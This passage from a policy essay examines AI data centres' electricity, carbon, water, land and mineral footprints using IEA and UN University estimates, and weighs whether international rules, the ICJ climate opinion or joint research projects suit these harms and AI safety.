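| **PUE of 1.4** | 11.6 | 4.6 |
| **Swiss grid (37 grams)** | 9.9 | 0.4 |
| **Indonesian grid (about 680 grams)** | 9.9 | 6.8 |

The local electricity grid affects a data centre's emissions more than any other factor in the table. Identical data centres would emit about 18 times as much in Indonesia as in Switzerland, based on the national figures in *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use* (Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues, 2026), a United Nations University report. Utilisation has the next largest effect, but it is hard for outsiders to check because Epoch AI estimates how much power a site can draw, not how much it does draw.

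The 946-megawatt figure is uncertain because Epoch AI infers a site's power from its visible cooling equipment or from the number and type of its chips. It finds that about 80% of its estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. An error of up to that factor in either direction would put the emissions between 2.8 and 5.6 million tonnes. The PUE matters less. By default, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for other operators, so the average over a year is probably lower.

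A grid's average carbon intensity can also mislead anyone deciding whether to allow a new data centre, because the added emissions depend on which power stations run to meet the extra demand. In Virginia, the owners of the coal-fired Clover Power Station have put off its retirement until 2045 as demand from data centres grows. A new data centre that keeps a plant like this open causes more emissions than an estimate based on the state's average would show.

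### Water, land, minerals and waste

AI uses water in data centres, many of which evaporate it for cooling, and in power generation. Analysts estimate a data centre's on-site water use by multiplying its computing energy by the litres the site needs per kilowatt-hour. They estimate the water used in power generation by multiplying the data centre's total electricity use by the litres needed to generate each kilowatt-hour.

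If the site in the worked example needed 1 litre of water per kilowatt-hour for cooling, it would use about 8 billion litres a year. Generating its electricity would use nearly 100 billion litres more, at the world average of about 10 litres per kilowatt-hour calculated from Aczel and colleagues' figures.

The harm from water use depends on where and when the water is used, as well as how much. Hydropower has a large water footprint because reservoirs lose water to evaporation, often in places with plenty of rain. Taking eight billion litres from one town's supply in a dry summer could do more damage. Figures also differ in whether they measure withdrawal, which is all the water a data centre takes from a source such as a river, or consumption, which is the part it does not return. Even a site that returns most of its water can strain a river or an aquifer if it withdraws too much at the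 wrong time of year.

Land use is estimated in a similar way, by multiplying electricity use by the area that power plants, reservoirs and fuel extraction occupy per kilowatt-hour. At the world average, the example site would need roughly 150 square kilometres, excluding the data centre itself. An area figure does not reflect the difference between a wind farm, where farmers can keep working between the turbines, and an open-cast coal mine.

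Reducing one kind of environmental harm can increase another. Aczel and colleagues calculate that switching from coal to bioenergy cuts carbon by 72% on average, but bioenergy needs more than 30 times as much water and 100 times as much land. Brazil's electricity comes largely from hydropower, so its carbon footprint is 77% below the world average but its water footprint is nearly three times the average. An authority comparing sites in Brazil and the United States would therefore favour Brazil if it judged them by carbon alone, and the United States if it judged them by water.

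The environmental harm from mining minerals for AI is harder to measure. Chips, batteries and servers need gallium, lithium, cobalt and rare earth elements. An analyst would have to know how much of each material the hardware contains, which mines supplied it and what damage each mine does. Aczel and colleagues describe polluted land and depleted water near mines but give no total for AI.

AI infrastructure is forecast to produce up to 2.5 million tonnes of electronic waste a year by 2030. Any such forecast depends on how soon companies replace their equipment. A company that keeps the same number of servers in use but makes each last six years instead of three throws away half as many each year.

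### Electricity use today and in 2030

Data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, and sites built mainly for AI used 50% more, according to the IEA. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* reports that world electricity use grew by 3% in 2025, to 28,600 terawatt-hours. Data centres made up a small share of total demand but about 8% of its growth.

In April 2026, the IEA projected that data centres would use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity. Its *World Energy Outlook* in November put the figure at about 1,000 (Kitson, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, 2026). In the outlook, AI facilities account for about three quarters of the increase (Asianet Newsable, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, 2026). The projection comes from the agency's Stated Policies Scenario (Euronews,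 *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026), which follows the policies governments have already set out, so new government limits could change the result.

The planned sites are large enough to make such growth plausible. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, reports that the outlook identifies 93 large "AI factories" with a projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts. Running constantly at that capacity, they would use about 440 terawatt-hours a year. But the IEA does not expect every planned project to go ahead, and shortages of chips, grid connections and equipment make the fastest growth less likely before 2030.

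Kitson reports that emissions are projected to rise 70% by 2030 while electricity use roughly doubles, which implies somewhat lower emissions per kilowatt-hour. Energy sources differ greatly between regions. By 2030, natural gas will supply around 60% of data centres' electricity in the United States, coal will supply nearly half in China, and renewable sources will supply around 70% in the European Union.

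In April, the IEA projected that data centres' emissions would double to around 350 million tonnes by 2035, about 2% of emissions from the world's electricity sector. That is a small share of global emissions, but the increase would come while most governments are trying to reduce the total.

### The United Nations University report

The UN University's Institute for Water, Environment and Health published its report in June 2026. Aczel and colleagues start with estimates of electricity use and multiply them by world-average footprints per kilowatt-hour:

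| | Electricity (terawatt-hours) | Carbon (million tonnes) | Water (trillion litres) | Land (square kilometres) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All data centres, 2025** | 448 | 189 | 4.5 | 6,900 |
| **AI only, 2025** | 93 | 40 | 0.9 | 1,400 |
| **All data centres, 2030** | 945 | 399 | 9.3 | 14,500 |
| **AI only, 2030** | 378 | 158 | 3.7 | 5,700 |

These totals cover only electricity generation. They exclude the water data centres use for cooling, the land they occupy, and the emissions from making chips and constructing buildings, so the totals are too low in those respects.

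In other respects, the UN University's estimates are probably too high. Nearly half of the world's data centres are in the United States, where generating a kilowatt-hour emits less carbon and uses less water and land than the world average. The 2030 figures also use the same carbon intensity as those for 2025, which assumes that grids will not get cleaner. The IEA's April projections imply emissions of about 175 million tonnes today. If emissions grew by 70%, they would reach roughly 300 million tonnes in 2030, a quarter less than the UN University estimate for almost the same amount of electricity.

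The UN University's estimate of 448 terawatt-hours for 2025 and the IEA's estimate of 485 are both consistent with about 415 in 2024. They differ because the UN University figure implies growth of 8% in 2025, while the IEA found growth of 17%.

Aczel and colleagues also translate their figures into everyday terms. For example, they calculate that data centres used enough electricity in 2025 to supply every home in Sub-Saharan Africa for more than two and a half years. The arithmetic may be right, but the result is striking partly because people there have so little electricity.

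Estimates of AI's share differ more than estimates of the total. The UN University report attributes 93 terawatt-hours to AI workloads in 2025. The IEA counts whole sites built mainly for AI and expects their electricity use to triple by 2030. If those sites also account for three quarters of the growth in the total, they would have used roughly 190 terawatt-hours in 2025, about twice the UN University figure. This is a rough inference from two separate IEA outlooks, and AI-focused sites may do other work too. A regulator who wanted to cap AI's electricity use would first have to decide whether to count everything these sites use or only what AI workloads use.

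### Training the most advanced systems

Even the lower figure covers far more than advanced AI. It includes ordinary recommendation systems, for example, which choose films and adverts. For the most capable models, researchers mostly have estimates of individual training runs:

- **GPT-3** (2020) used about 1.3 gigawatt-hours over 34 days.
- **GPT-4** (2023) probably used 50 to 70 gigawatt-hours over 100 days. OpenAI has not disclosed the figure.
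- **Llama 3 405B** (2024), from Meta, reportedly used 21 gigawatt-hours.
- **GPT-5** (2025) may have needed about 100 gigawatt-hours, but Aczel and colleagues reached this number by extrapolating from earlier models and had no data on the run itself.

Aczel and colleagues estimate that training GPT-4 emitted about 25,000 tonnes of CO2 equivalent, assuming world-average carbon intensities. Wang and colleagues estimate that training 5,227 popular models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, emitted about 60,000 tonnes, plus or minus 24,000. The methods differ, so the comparison is rough, but training a single leading model may have emitted as much as training about 2,000 average open models. A rule that applied only to the largest training runs could therefore cover a large part of training emissions while exempting most developers.

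These runs use little energy compared with what today's sites can use. At full capacity, Colossus 2 would use as much as a GPT-4 run, 60 gigawatt-hours, in under three days. A 100-day run that occupied the whole site would use nearly 40 times as much as GPT-4 did. Epoch AI cautions that companies may split a site among many jobs, so this figure is closer to an upper limit than an estimate. The three largest sites in the group's ranking would together use about 25 terawatt-hours a year at full capacity, excluding cooling, but nobody outside the companies knows how much of that goes to advanced AI.

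Better data would not be hard to produce. OpenAI reported that training GPT-OSS-120B, a model it released openly, used 2.5 gigawatt-hours of energy. Such disclosure is rare. Hugging Face has had a field for reporting emissions since 2022, but Wang and colleagues found that developers had filled it in for fewer than 0.2% of entries. United Nations University's *UN Secretary-General launches AI Environmental Transparency Initiative* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Secretary-General asked AI companies to publish their carbon, water and land footprints.

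### Why one query looks so small

Developers have been more willing to publish figures for a single query. Google reported in August 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours. Two months earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had given an average of 0.34 for ChatGPT. Aczel and colleagues use 0.42, an outside estimate fairly close to the companies' figures. A 10-watt bulb uses 0.42 watt-hours in two and a half minutes.

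ChatGPT handles about 2.5 billion prompts a day. At 0.42 watt-hours each, they use 383 gigawatt-hours a year, or 0.4% of the 93 terawatt-hours attributed to AI in 2025. The small figure for a prompt and the large total for AI can both be right, because short text prompts are a small part of what AI does. People sometimes wrongly cite one figure as evidence against the other.

Other tasks use far more energy. Generating a typical AI image takes about 2.9 watt-hours, and a long, high-resolution video clip can take more than 400. In common video models, doubling the number of frames roughly quadruples the energy used. The IEA estimates that reasoning tasks, where a model works through many steps before answering, and agentic tasks, where it acts on its own for a long time, can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer.

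The median energy use per query doesn't reflect the few tasks that use far more energy than the rest. If 99 short prompts use 0.3 watt-hours each and one long agentic task uses 300, the median is 0.3 watt-hours but the average is 3.3, and the long task accounts for about nine tenths of the energy. Per-query figures also usually leave out training, failed experiments, and the AI that runs inside search engines and social media without a user's prompt.

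These omissions may still not explain the whole gap. Aczel and colleagues cite an estimate that running finished models accounts for 80 to 90% of AI's energy use. If so, ChatGPT's text prompts would use about half a percent of that energy, which seems low for the best-known AI product. Perhaps video, agents and recommendation systems use most of the rest, or companies use more energy for training and research than the estimate allows. Outsiders cannot tell without data from the companies.

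Published water figures also differ because they count different uses of water. Google counted only the water its data centres use for cooling, and put its median prompt at 0.26 millilitres, or about 1.1 litres per kilowatt-hour. The UN University method counts only the water used to generate electricity, and would give about 2.4 millilitres for the same prompt. A full count would add the two figures.

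According to the IEA, energy use per AI task has recently fallen by at least a factor of ten each year, but electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose 50% in 2025. If each task needs a tenth of the energy and people run fifteen times as many tasks, total use rises by half. Some of the growth in tasks may be a rebound effect, in which greater efficiency makes AI cheaper and so increases its use. Some would have happened anyway as models became more capable, and researchers cannot separate the two causes using the totals alone.

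### Who bears the costs

Greenhouse gases cause harm worldwide, but most of AI's other environmental harms occur near data centres, power stations, mines and dumps. These can seriously harm a community even when the quantities involved are a trivial share of the world total.

Microsoft's data centre complex at Middenmeer in the Netherlands used about 84 million litres of water in 2021, roughly 0.002% of the UN University's 2025 water total for data centres. But 2021 was a drought year, and earlier estimates had been only 12 to 20 million litres. Local farmers have opposed the site since. In Querétaro, the centre of Mexico's data centre industry, new sites draw on limited supplies while a long drought shrinks the reservoirs. Google's permit for its site in Mesa, Arizona, allows up to 5.5 billion litres a year, though actual use may be lower.

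Data centres can also strain electricity systems. In 2023 they used 21% of Ireland's metered electricity, up from 5% in 2015 and more than all the country's urban households used. The grid operator, EirGrid, has stopped approving new connections around Dublin until 2028. According to Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), North America accounts for 80% of the power in developers' 2025 proposals for giant data centres, so it may face more of this strain.

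Whether data centres raise other people's electricity bills depends on where they are and who pays for the grid. The IEA points out that a large, steady customer can lower prices where there is spare capacity, because it helps pay for existing power plants and lines. Where supply is tight, the same customer may force utilities to build more. Data centres also tend to request larger connections than they need at first. If a utility builds for demand that arrives late or never, households could pay for the unused equipment unless regulators charge the data centre for it.

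Places that host data centres also gain tax revenue, some jobs and more control over an important technology, although these gains may go to the whole country while one district loses its water. Countries without data centres avoid the local damage but depend on foreign companies for access to AI. Only 32 countries have data centres that specialise in AI, and the United States and China have more than 90% of those facilities.

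Mining regions may be worst off. Companies extract and process many of the minerals used in AI hardware in countries with weak environmental oversight, often in the Global South, and this work can pollute land and use up water. Discarded hardware that isn't properly recycled can also leak lead, cadmium and mercury into soil and water. Aczel and colleagues describe these harms only in general terms and do not estimate how much of the damage in any one place is due to AI. A mining town that wanted compensation from AI companies would struggle to prove how much of the damage they caused, because the same minerals also go into phones, cars and weapons.

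## Do shared benefits and environmental costs call for international rules?

International rules make sense when states acting separately would leave people worse off than an agreement would, even after counting the burdens of the agreement itself. Something can affect everyone without meeting this condition. For example, if a laboratory in Seoul publishes a better way to detect cancer, people in every country may gain, and nobody needs a treaty for it. Some of AI's benefits and harms meet the condition, but many don't.

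*Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026), a study by the Berlin think tank GPPi, argues that countries cannot regulate AI effectively on their own. AI products and risks cross borders, and a company that sells in fifty countries may face fifty conflicting sets of rules. These are good reasons to coordinate some rules, but greenhouse gases, river water and cancer tests raise different problems, so "AI" is too broad a category for a single answer.

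### Why states under-provide global public goods

Suppose ten states can each spend $10 million on research into making AI safe, and each contribution produces knowledge worth $3 million to each state, or $30 million in total. If all ten contribute, each gets $30 million in benefits, or $20 million after subtracting what it spent. A state that spends nothing while the other nine contribute gets $27 million, which is $7 million more than if it had contributed. Every state therefore has the same incentive to hold back, and if they all do, none of them benefits.

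Blomquist and colleagues see this free-rider problem in AI safety among both states and companies. A company pays for its own safety work but cannot capture most of the benefit. Rivalry makes the problem worse for states, because each may fear that its competitors will spend the same money on weapons or economic advantage.

Free riding is not inevitable, though. If one state in the example gained $12 million from its own contribution, it would pay regardless of what the others did. Blomquist and colleagues use the economist Mancur Olson's term "privileged group" for actors in this position, and suggest that great powers may be one. These powers might enforce safety standards to protect themselves, which would also protect everyone else. But the standards would probably suit the powers that wrote them, and uncoordinated decisions could still intensify the race between those powers.

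### Sums, weakest links and best efforts

How much agreement a problem requires depends on how states' efforts combine. In their Oxford study, published in March 2025, Blomquist and colleagues distinguish three patterns.

A tonne of emissions avoided in Texas helps the climate as much as a tonne avoided in Norway, so an agreement among some large emitters is useful even if others stay out.

Containing a dangerous AI system depends on the least secure state that could host it. If twenty states could host such a system and nineteen keep it secure, the twentieth still exposes everyone. A partial agreement may therefore achieve little, and well-prepared states have a selfish reason to help the least prepared one. Few countries have the data centres to train a leading model, but if someone steals the weights, containment then depends on every country with enough hardware to run them.

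A discovery depends on the single best effort, since one working method for checking an AI system's safety is worth more than twenty half-finished ones. One rich state or company may be able to pay for the work alone, so agreement matters more for spreading the discovery than for making it. Blomquist and colleagues identify a "safety-capability paradox", in which research that helps people understand a model may also help them build a stronger one. The state that makes the discovery may then prefer to keep it secret. Procedures that add little capability, such as shutdown mechanisms and incident response plans, are easier to share.

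The main benefits and harms of AI fit this scheme as follows:

| Benefit or harm | How efforts combine | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| **Greenhouse gases from electricity and chip-making** | Sum | Cuts by as many large emitters as possible |
| **Escape or misuse of a dangerous system** | Weakest link | A minimum standard in every state that could host one |
| **A new drug or safety technique** | Single best effort | One capable funder and a way to share the result |
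| **AI services for people who cannot pay** | Sum of contributions | Donors who split the bill |
| **Water from a local aquifer** | No global effect | National or local rules |
| **Pollution from mines and dumps** | Local harm, foreign buyers | Rules at the site or in buying countries |

AI services for poor people are closer to a club good than a public good, but funding them creates a similar problem, because a government that wants poor people to have access would still prefer another government to pay.

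A statement by Chinese and Western scientists who met in Venice in 2024 combines two of the patterns. The group includes Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of computing's Turing Award. According to Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, they want an international body to ensure that states adopt minimum precautions, including model registration, which addresses the weakest link. They also want independent funds for safety and verification research that eventually equal a third of AI research and development, which would support the best effort. The scientists call AI *safety* a global public good because loss of control or malicious use could be catastrophic for everyone. Their argument is not a case for sharing AI's profits or limiting its water use.

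### What a tonne of carbon dioxide costs

The case for coordination is clearest for emissions, because a state acting only in its own interest would charge too little for them. Suppose a tonne of carbon dioxide does $200 of damage worldwide and the state where it is emitted suffers 15% of that, or $30. Self-interest then justifies a charge of only $30 per tonne. The other $170 is an externality that falls on people abroad.

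The data centre in the earlier example, which is the size of Colossus 2, would emit about 4 million tonnes a year, doing $800 million of damage worldwide but only $120 million at home. If cleaner power cost $80 for each tonne avoided, the operator would pay the $30 charge and keep polluting. The government would have no selfish reason to raise the charge, since its country would spend $80 per tonne to save itself $30. The world would lose a net $120 for each tonne the operator could have avoided.

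An agreement lets its members count the benefits that each one's cut brings to the others. If the members together suffer 60% of the damage, they can justify a charge of $120, and the operator switches to cleaner power. Even a group that suffers just over 40% would be enough to make the $80 measure worthwhile. An emissions agreement therefore does not have to include everyone, although a larger group would justify a higher charge.

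The figures are illustrative, and governments do not reason only in this way. Some care about people abroad, and some want the cleaner air that closing a coal plant brings at home. Others charge nothing, even for the damage to their own citizens. But for a small island state that suffers a ten-thousandth of the damage, self-interest would justify charging only two cents a tonne, however badly the sea threatens it. It can protect itself only by getting other countries to cut their emissions.

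### Harms that stay within one country

When a data centre draws down a local aquifer, the country that hosts it suffers all the damage, compared with 15% in the carbon example. A charge based on that country's self-interest would therefore cover the full cost, so Spain, for example, could protect its farmers without Brazil's agreement.

*Artificial Intelligence, the Environment and Resource Conflict* (2025) uses local disputes over data centres to argue for global governance. In Castilla-La Mancha, Spain, farmers are alarmed by a proposed Meta data centre that would use about 665 million litres of water a year, roughly eight times what Microsoft's Middenmeer complex used in 2021. In Alberta, Canada, the Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation opposes a $70 billion project that it considers a threat to land and water. These conflicts are serious, and they show that data centres can cause similar problems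 in many places, but they don't show that those places must solve the problems together.

Local rules can still fail because a national government may want the investment more than it cares about one district's wells, or because a poor country may lack inspectors. Foreign governments could help by sharing methods for measuring water use or paying to train officials, but the farmers mainly need a say in their own country's decision. If an aquifer runs under a border, only the two countries above it have a reason to make an agreement.

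The case for action abroad is stronger for mining. *Artificial Intelligence, the Environment and Resource Conflict* describes technology companies' links to minerals from places such as the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where armed groups use mining to fund violence. The country where the mine is may be unable to stop this, but the countries where the buyers are based can require them to check their suppliers. According to the article, however, research explicitly linking AI's growth to conflict is still limited.

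### How strict rules can move data centres

A country that acts alone may drive data centres abroad. At 400 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, a charge of $200 a tonne adds 8 cents to each kilowatt-hour. The example data centre would pay about $800 million a year, which its owner could avoid by building in a country with no charge. The country with the charge would then lose the investment. If the other country's grid were as carbon-intensive as Indonesia's, the site's emissions would also rise from 4 million to 6.8 million tonnes a year, adding to global warming.

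Blomquist and colleagues call such moves "regulatory flight" and see them as a reason for broad participation in shared standards. AI training is relatively easy to relocate because its product is a file that the owner can send anywhere. But a developer also needs chips, a large grid connection, building permits and a government it trusts. Services that must respond quickly also work best near their users. Few countries can offer all of this to a large site. The threat to leave may therefore matter more than departures themselves, since a government worried about losing developers could lower its charge before any of them move.

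A rule can still serve its purpose when it causes a data centre to relocate. A water limit works if it moves one from a dry valley to a rainy coast, and a carbon charge works if it moves one from Indonesia to Switzerland, where generating electricity emits less carbon. But a company may instead move to an equally dry place because the rules there are weaker and there are fewer inspectors.

States have two main ways to respond. The main host countries, above all the United States and China, could adopt similar charges, or a state could apply its rules to all companies that sell there, wherever they run their computers. The Venice scientists propose something similar for safety, with access to markets conditional on meeting global standards. To do this for emissions, a regulator would need reliable data from sites in other countries, and those countries might refuse to provide it.

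### Proposals for a framework convention

A framework convention is a treaty that sets out shared aims and procedures and leaves specific commitments to later agreements, often called protocols. The UN's climate convention works this way. Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues propose one for AI in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (2024), published by the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. They identify three problems that probably require international cooperation: sharing AI's benefits, reducing its severe risks, and making legitimate decisions about its future. They think national or local authorities can manage many other AI issues.

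They would start with a protocol on public safety, because the harm could be extreme, could arrive within a few years, and is something all states want to avoid. Its restrictions would depend on the risk that an AI system poses to the world:

- **Negligible risk:** each government regulates the system or not, as it prefers.
- **Manageable risk:** the developer needs a licence, which a national authority could issue under common standards.
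- **Tolerable risk:** only a joint international laboratory may develop and run the system.
- **Unacceptable risk:** nobody may develop the system until better safety measures exist.

This design fits the weakest-link problem well because it limits agreement to the systems that could harm people everywhere. It also gives global public benefit a specific role, since under one proposed principle the world should accept global risks from AI only where global benefits sufficiently justify them. A developer with a risky but profitable system would have to show what people outside the company would gain. The hard part is deciding which tier a system belongs in before anyone has built it, and Cass-Beggs and colleagues leave that to "the best available science".

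The proposal barely addresses environmental responsibility. Its nine possible protocols cover subjects such as access, military use and concentrations of power, but not AI's emissions or its use of water and minerals. It mostly mentions the environment as something AI could help to protect. Leaving out emissions is reasonable if the climate treaties already cover them, but the proposal also leaves AI's mining and waste to other agreements.

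A broad convention can attract many signatures by postponing difficult issues. Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, think such a convention may still be the most practical choice, provided it also sets specific obligations on issues where states already agree. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) similarly proposes a single framework with annexes that governments could negotiate and put into practice. The annexes would cover common tests for leading models, fairer access to AI, and ways to make different countries' rules work together.

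Blomquist and colleagues are more cautious about starting at the global level. Nuclear, aviation and food safety rules began nationally or regionally and spread later. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, for example, the United States improved its safety rules, which eventually contributed to international standards. Calling safety everyone's responsibility can also let the few companies and states that build advanced AI avoid blame. Blomquist and colleagues argue that negotiating a treaty on a safety measure may waste time if one organisation can carry it out alone. A gradual approach suits problems that give warnings, as Three Mile Island did. It is riskier if the first serious failure could be a global catastrophe, as Cass-Beggs and colleagues fear.

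### The International Court of Justice's climate opinion

The economic argument shows that states would gain from cooperating on emissions, but not that they have a duty to do so. In an advisory opinion on 23 July 2025, the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, unanimously concluded that states do have this duty. Advisory opinions answer legal questions from UN bodies. They are not binding, but they can clarify binding law.

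Much of the reasoning relies on customary international law, the rules that states generally follow because they believe the law requires them to. These rules bind states whether or not they have signed a relevant treaty. The International Court of Justice traces the duty to prevent cross-border environmental harm to the 1941 Trail Smelter arbitration between the United States and Canada. The tribunal held that no state may let people use its territory in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state.

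This rule is harder to apply to climate change than to smoke from one smelter, because the harm comes from everyone's combined emissions. The Court held that the duty still applies, and that it can cover even an activity whose own emissions are insignificant. States must act with "due diligence", which means making suitable laws, enforcing them and monitoring public and private operators. The standard is stringent, and states with greater resources must do more to meet it.

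The Court also found that states have a duty to cooperate, since no state can protect the climate alone. "Co-operation is not a matter of choice for States", it wrote. States do not have to conclude new treaties, but they must try in good faith to find some form of collective action. They cannot defend a weak effort by claiming that it is voluntary and that nobody else may examine it.

The shared harm from emissions therefore provides legal as well as economic grounds for international coordination. The opinion does not extend the legal grounds to AI's benefits, and a state does not breach a duty to prevent climate harm by keeping its best models to itself.

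### How far the opinion reaches private data centres

The International Court of Justice's advisory opinion applies to private data centres only through governments. Chatham House's *The ICJ’s climate ruling* (2025) notes that the Court did not create direct obligations for businesses, but affirmed that states must regulate them. Foster (2025), in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*, calls the duty to regulate private actors the opinion's "golden thread". An AI company does not break international law by emitting 4 million tonnes a year, but its host state might if it has not taken the necessary measures to limit private emissions.

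A government might approve a gas-powered data centre of that size without assessing its emissions. The International Court of Justice considers it important that states assess the environmental impact of "particularly significant" proposed activities that emit greenhouse gases. A site this large plausibly qualifies, but the Court gave no threshold in tonnes, and each state decides what its assessments must contain. The government could also argue that its economy-wide policies are strict enough. According to the Court, full compliance with the climate treaties in good faith suggests that a state substantially meets its customary duties too. A state could therefore satisfy the opinion without any rule on AI.

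A flooded island state seeking compensation would have to bring its claim against the government, not the company. It would need to show a "sufficiently direct and certain" causal link between the government's failure and its own losses. The Court said this link is more tenuous for climate change than for local pollution, though not impossible to prove. A single data centre would probably be only a small part of the evidence. A court can find that a state broke its obligations without proof of damage, so it would be easier to argue that a government must start regulating than to win compensation.

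States' duties are less clear when a company based in one country builds in another. The host state has a duty to regulate what happens on its territory. But CWRRR's *The ICJ Says Climate Action is a Legal Duty for All Countries* notes that the Court did not address whether a state must control its companies' conduct abroad. This weakens the opinion as an answer to relocation, because a country that loses a data centre to a neighbour with laxer rules may have no clear duty to regulate it there.

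### The General Assembly resolution

On 20 May 2026, the UN General Assembly voted by 141 to 8, with 28 abstentions, to welcome the International Court of Justice's opinion on climate change and call on states to comply with their obligations. IISD's *UN Initiates Follow-up to ICJ Opinion on Climate Change* lists the opponents as Belarus, Iran, Israel, Liberia, Russia, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Yemen. Schonhardt (2026), in *UN climate resolution passes despite US opposition*, reports that China voted in favour, and Tandon (2026), in *DeBriefed 22 May 2026*, reports that India abstained.

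The UN General Assembly's resolution *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2026) is not binding, and neither is the court opinion it addresses. But the resolution is evidence of what most governments believe the law requires, and customary international law depends partly on such beliefs. Even some supporters had reservations. Canada's representative called the resolution's account of the opinion incomplete and "at times inaccurate". The resolution asks states to prevent activities under their control from significantly harming the climate, but does not mention AI, data centres or companies.

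The resolution also does not create a body to judge whether states have complied. It requests a report from the UN Secretary-General, due in 2027, on advancing compliance, but the report must not imply that any state is responsible for a breach. In its statement *UN* (2026), the campaign group Climate Rights International blames high-emitting states for weakening this part of the text.

The vote matters most for AI because the opponents included the United States, which hosts more data centres than any other country. The United States has left the Paris Agreement on climate change and has begun to leave the UN climate convention, but Foster argues that customary law still binds it. The US representative rejected that reasoning, told the Assembly that the climate treaties are the only source of states' climate obligations, and warned of interference with each state's right to manage its own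 energy policy. The Court's view is more authoritative, but the Court cannot make the United States regulate its data centres.

### Would a general carbon price be enough?

Economists might accept everything so far about emissions and still see no reason for rules about AI. A tonne of carbon dioxide from a data centre does the same damage as one from a cement works. Suppose it costs $150 to avoid a tonne at the data centre and $20 at the cement works. Under a rule that covers only data centres, avoiding a tonne would cost $150, whereas a single carbon price would lead the cement works to cut first, at $20. If a country already caps its total emissions, a limit on data centres may just leave more of the allowance for other emitters.

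This is a strong argument against a separate emissions cap for AI, but it doesn't rule out international rules, because states have the same selfish reason to set a general carbon price too low. A carbon price also doesn't cover water, land, mining or discarded hardware. Where no adequate price exists, a government may reasonably regulate a fast-growing source of demand before companies build power stations that will run for decades.

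Supporters of sector rules can also cite aviation's international scheme for offsetting emissions, but it gives only modest support to a treaty on AI's emissions. An aircraft flying between continents crosses the high seas, where no country is clearly responsible for its emissions. A data centre stays in one country, whose government can already charge the power stations that supply it.

### Could coordination slow useful work or protect the leaders?

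Rules can delay beneficial research, and they usually burden small developers most. A $20 million licence would add 2% to the cost of a $1 billion training run but 40% to the cost of a $50 million one, so the leading companies might welcome such a rule. Governments in poorer countries fear that rich states will secure their own lead and then set the conditions for developing AI. Blomquist and colleagues report that critics of climate governance have made the same complaint about imposing uniform duties for a problem that countries caused unequally.

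The usual reply is to make duties depend on risk and capacity. Under the proposal from Cass-Beggs and colleagues, a low-risk system would need no international approval. Climate treaties recognise "common but differentiated responsibilities", which means all states have duties but richer and higher-emitting ones must do more. A similar principle for AI could exempt small developers and give poorer states more time or help. Benefit sharing could also give poorer states a reason to sign an agreement.

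These replies address the burden of rules better than the question of who writes them. A small group of states could agree quickly, and an agreement on emissions would help everyone. For dangerous systems, though, the group would eventually need all the states it had left out, and they may reject standards they had no part in choosing. But if states wait for everyone to agree, a few companies in rich countries will continue to make the decisions. The case for starting with a small group is therefore stronger if outsiders can later join on equal terms and renegotiate the rules.

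### Are environmental arguments a proxy?

Some people want AI slowed because they fear for their jobs, distrust technology companies or think superintelligence could kill everyone. Critics suspect that these people make environmental arguments instead because water and carbon are easier to put into a planning objection. The suspicion is sometimes reasonable. If a campaigner still opposes a data centre after its owner switches to clean power and recycled water, the environment was probably not the main concern.

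Poor figures add to the suspicion. *Artificial Intelligence, the Environment and Resource Conflict* repeats an estimate that writing a 100-word email with GPT-4 uses 519 millilitres of water. That is nearly 200 times the figure for a median Gemini prompt, even when the Gemini figure includes the water used to generate electricity. Differences in the models, dates and length of text may explain some of the gap, but a regulator who relied on the higher number would badly overestimate the water most prompts use.

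However, a person's motives do not make their argument wrong. If a data centre would empty a town's wells, that harm is the same whether the objector cares about water or opposes AI. People can also have several sincere reasons for the same view. It is better to ask whether the evidence is sound and whether the objector would apply the same standard to a steelworks that used as much water and power.

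Supporters of AI can also use arguments that don't reflect their main motives. A company may talk about curing disease when it mainly wants a cheap grid connection. *Artificial Intelligence, the Environment and Resource Conflict* warns that companies could use the efficiency of models such as China's DeepSeek-R1 to distract from the rest of the industry's environmental harm. Blomquist and colleagues describe a similar practice called "safety-washing", in which developers present advances in capability as advances in safety.

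Rules based on a proxy miss their real target. Someone worried about dangerous AI might support a strict limit on emissions from training, but that limit would block a harmless weather model trained on coal power and allow a dangerous model trained on hydropower.

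## Should advanced AI research be pooled in a joint international project?

States could go beyond common rules and do some of the research together. Cass-Beggs and colleagues would reserve the riskiest permitted systems for a joint laboratory. Ho and colleagues describe a Frontier AI Collaborative, which would bring advanced AI to countries that cannot build it, and an AI Safety Project, which would study how to make advanced AI safe. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose giving one institution a monopoly on the most powerful systems. Seven European governments have launched a joint laboratory, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which the French presidency announced in *Europe Launches EFAI* (Élysée, 2026).

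| | Who joins | Who does the research | Who receives the results | What outsiders may not do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Frontier AI Collaborative** | Governments and companies | Mostly companies under contract | Underserved countries and members | No ban |
| **AI Safety Project** | A few governments, companies and civil-society groups at first | Safety experts it recruits | Everyone, for safety findings | No ban |
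| **MAGIC** | Any state that signs | Vetted experts in a secure facility | States that sign | Train large models |
| **EFAI** | Seven EU states, the European Commission and companies | A new non-profit laboratory | Anyone who can use its open research | No ban |

### The Frontier AI Collaborative

Ho and colleagues give three reasons why companies may serve poorer countries badly. A commercial system may not work well in local languages or conditions, and it may cost too much. To stop rivals from copying the system, its developer may also restrict access so tightly that local programmers cannot adapt it.

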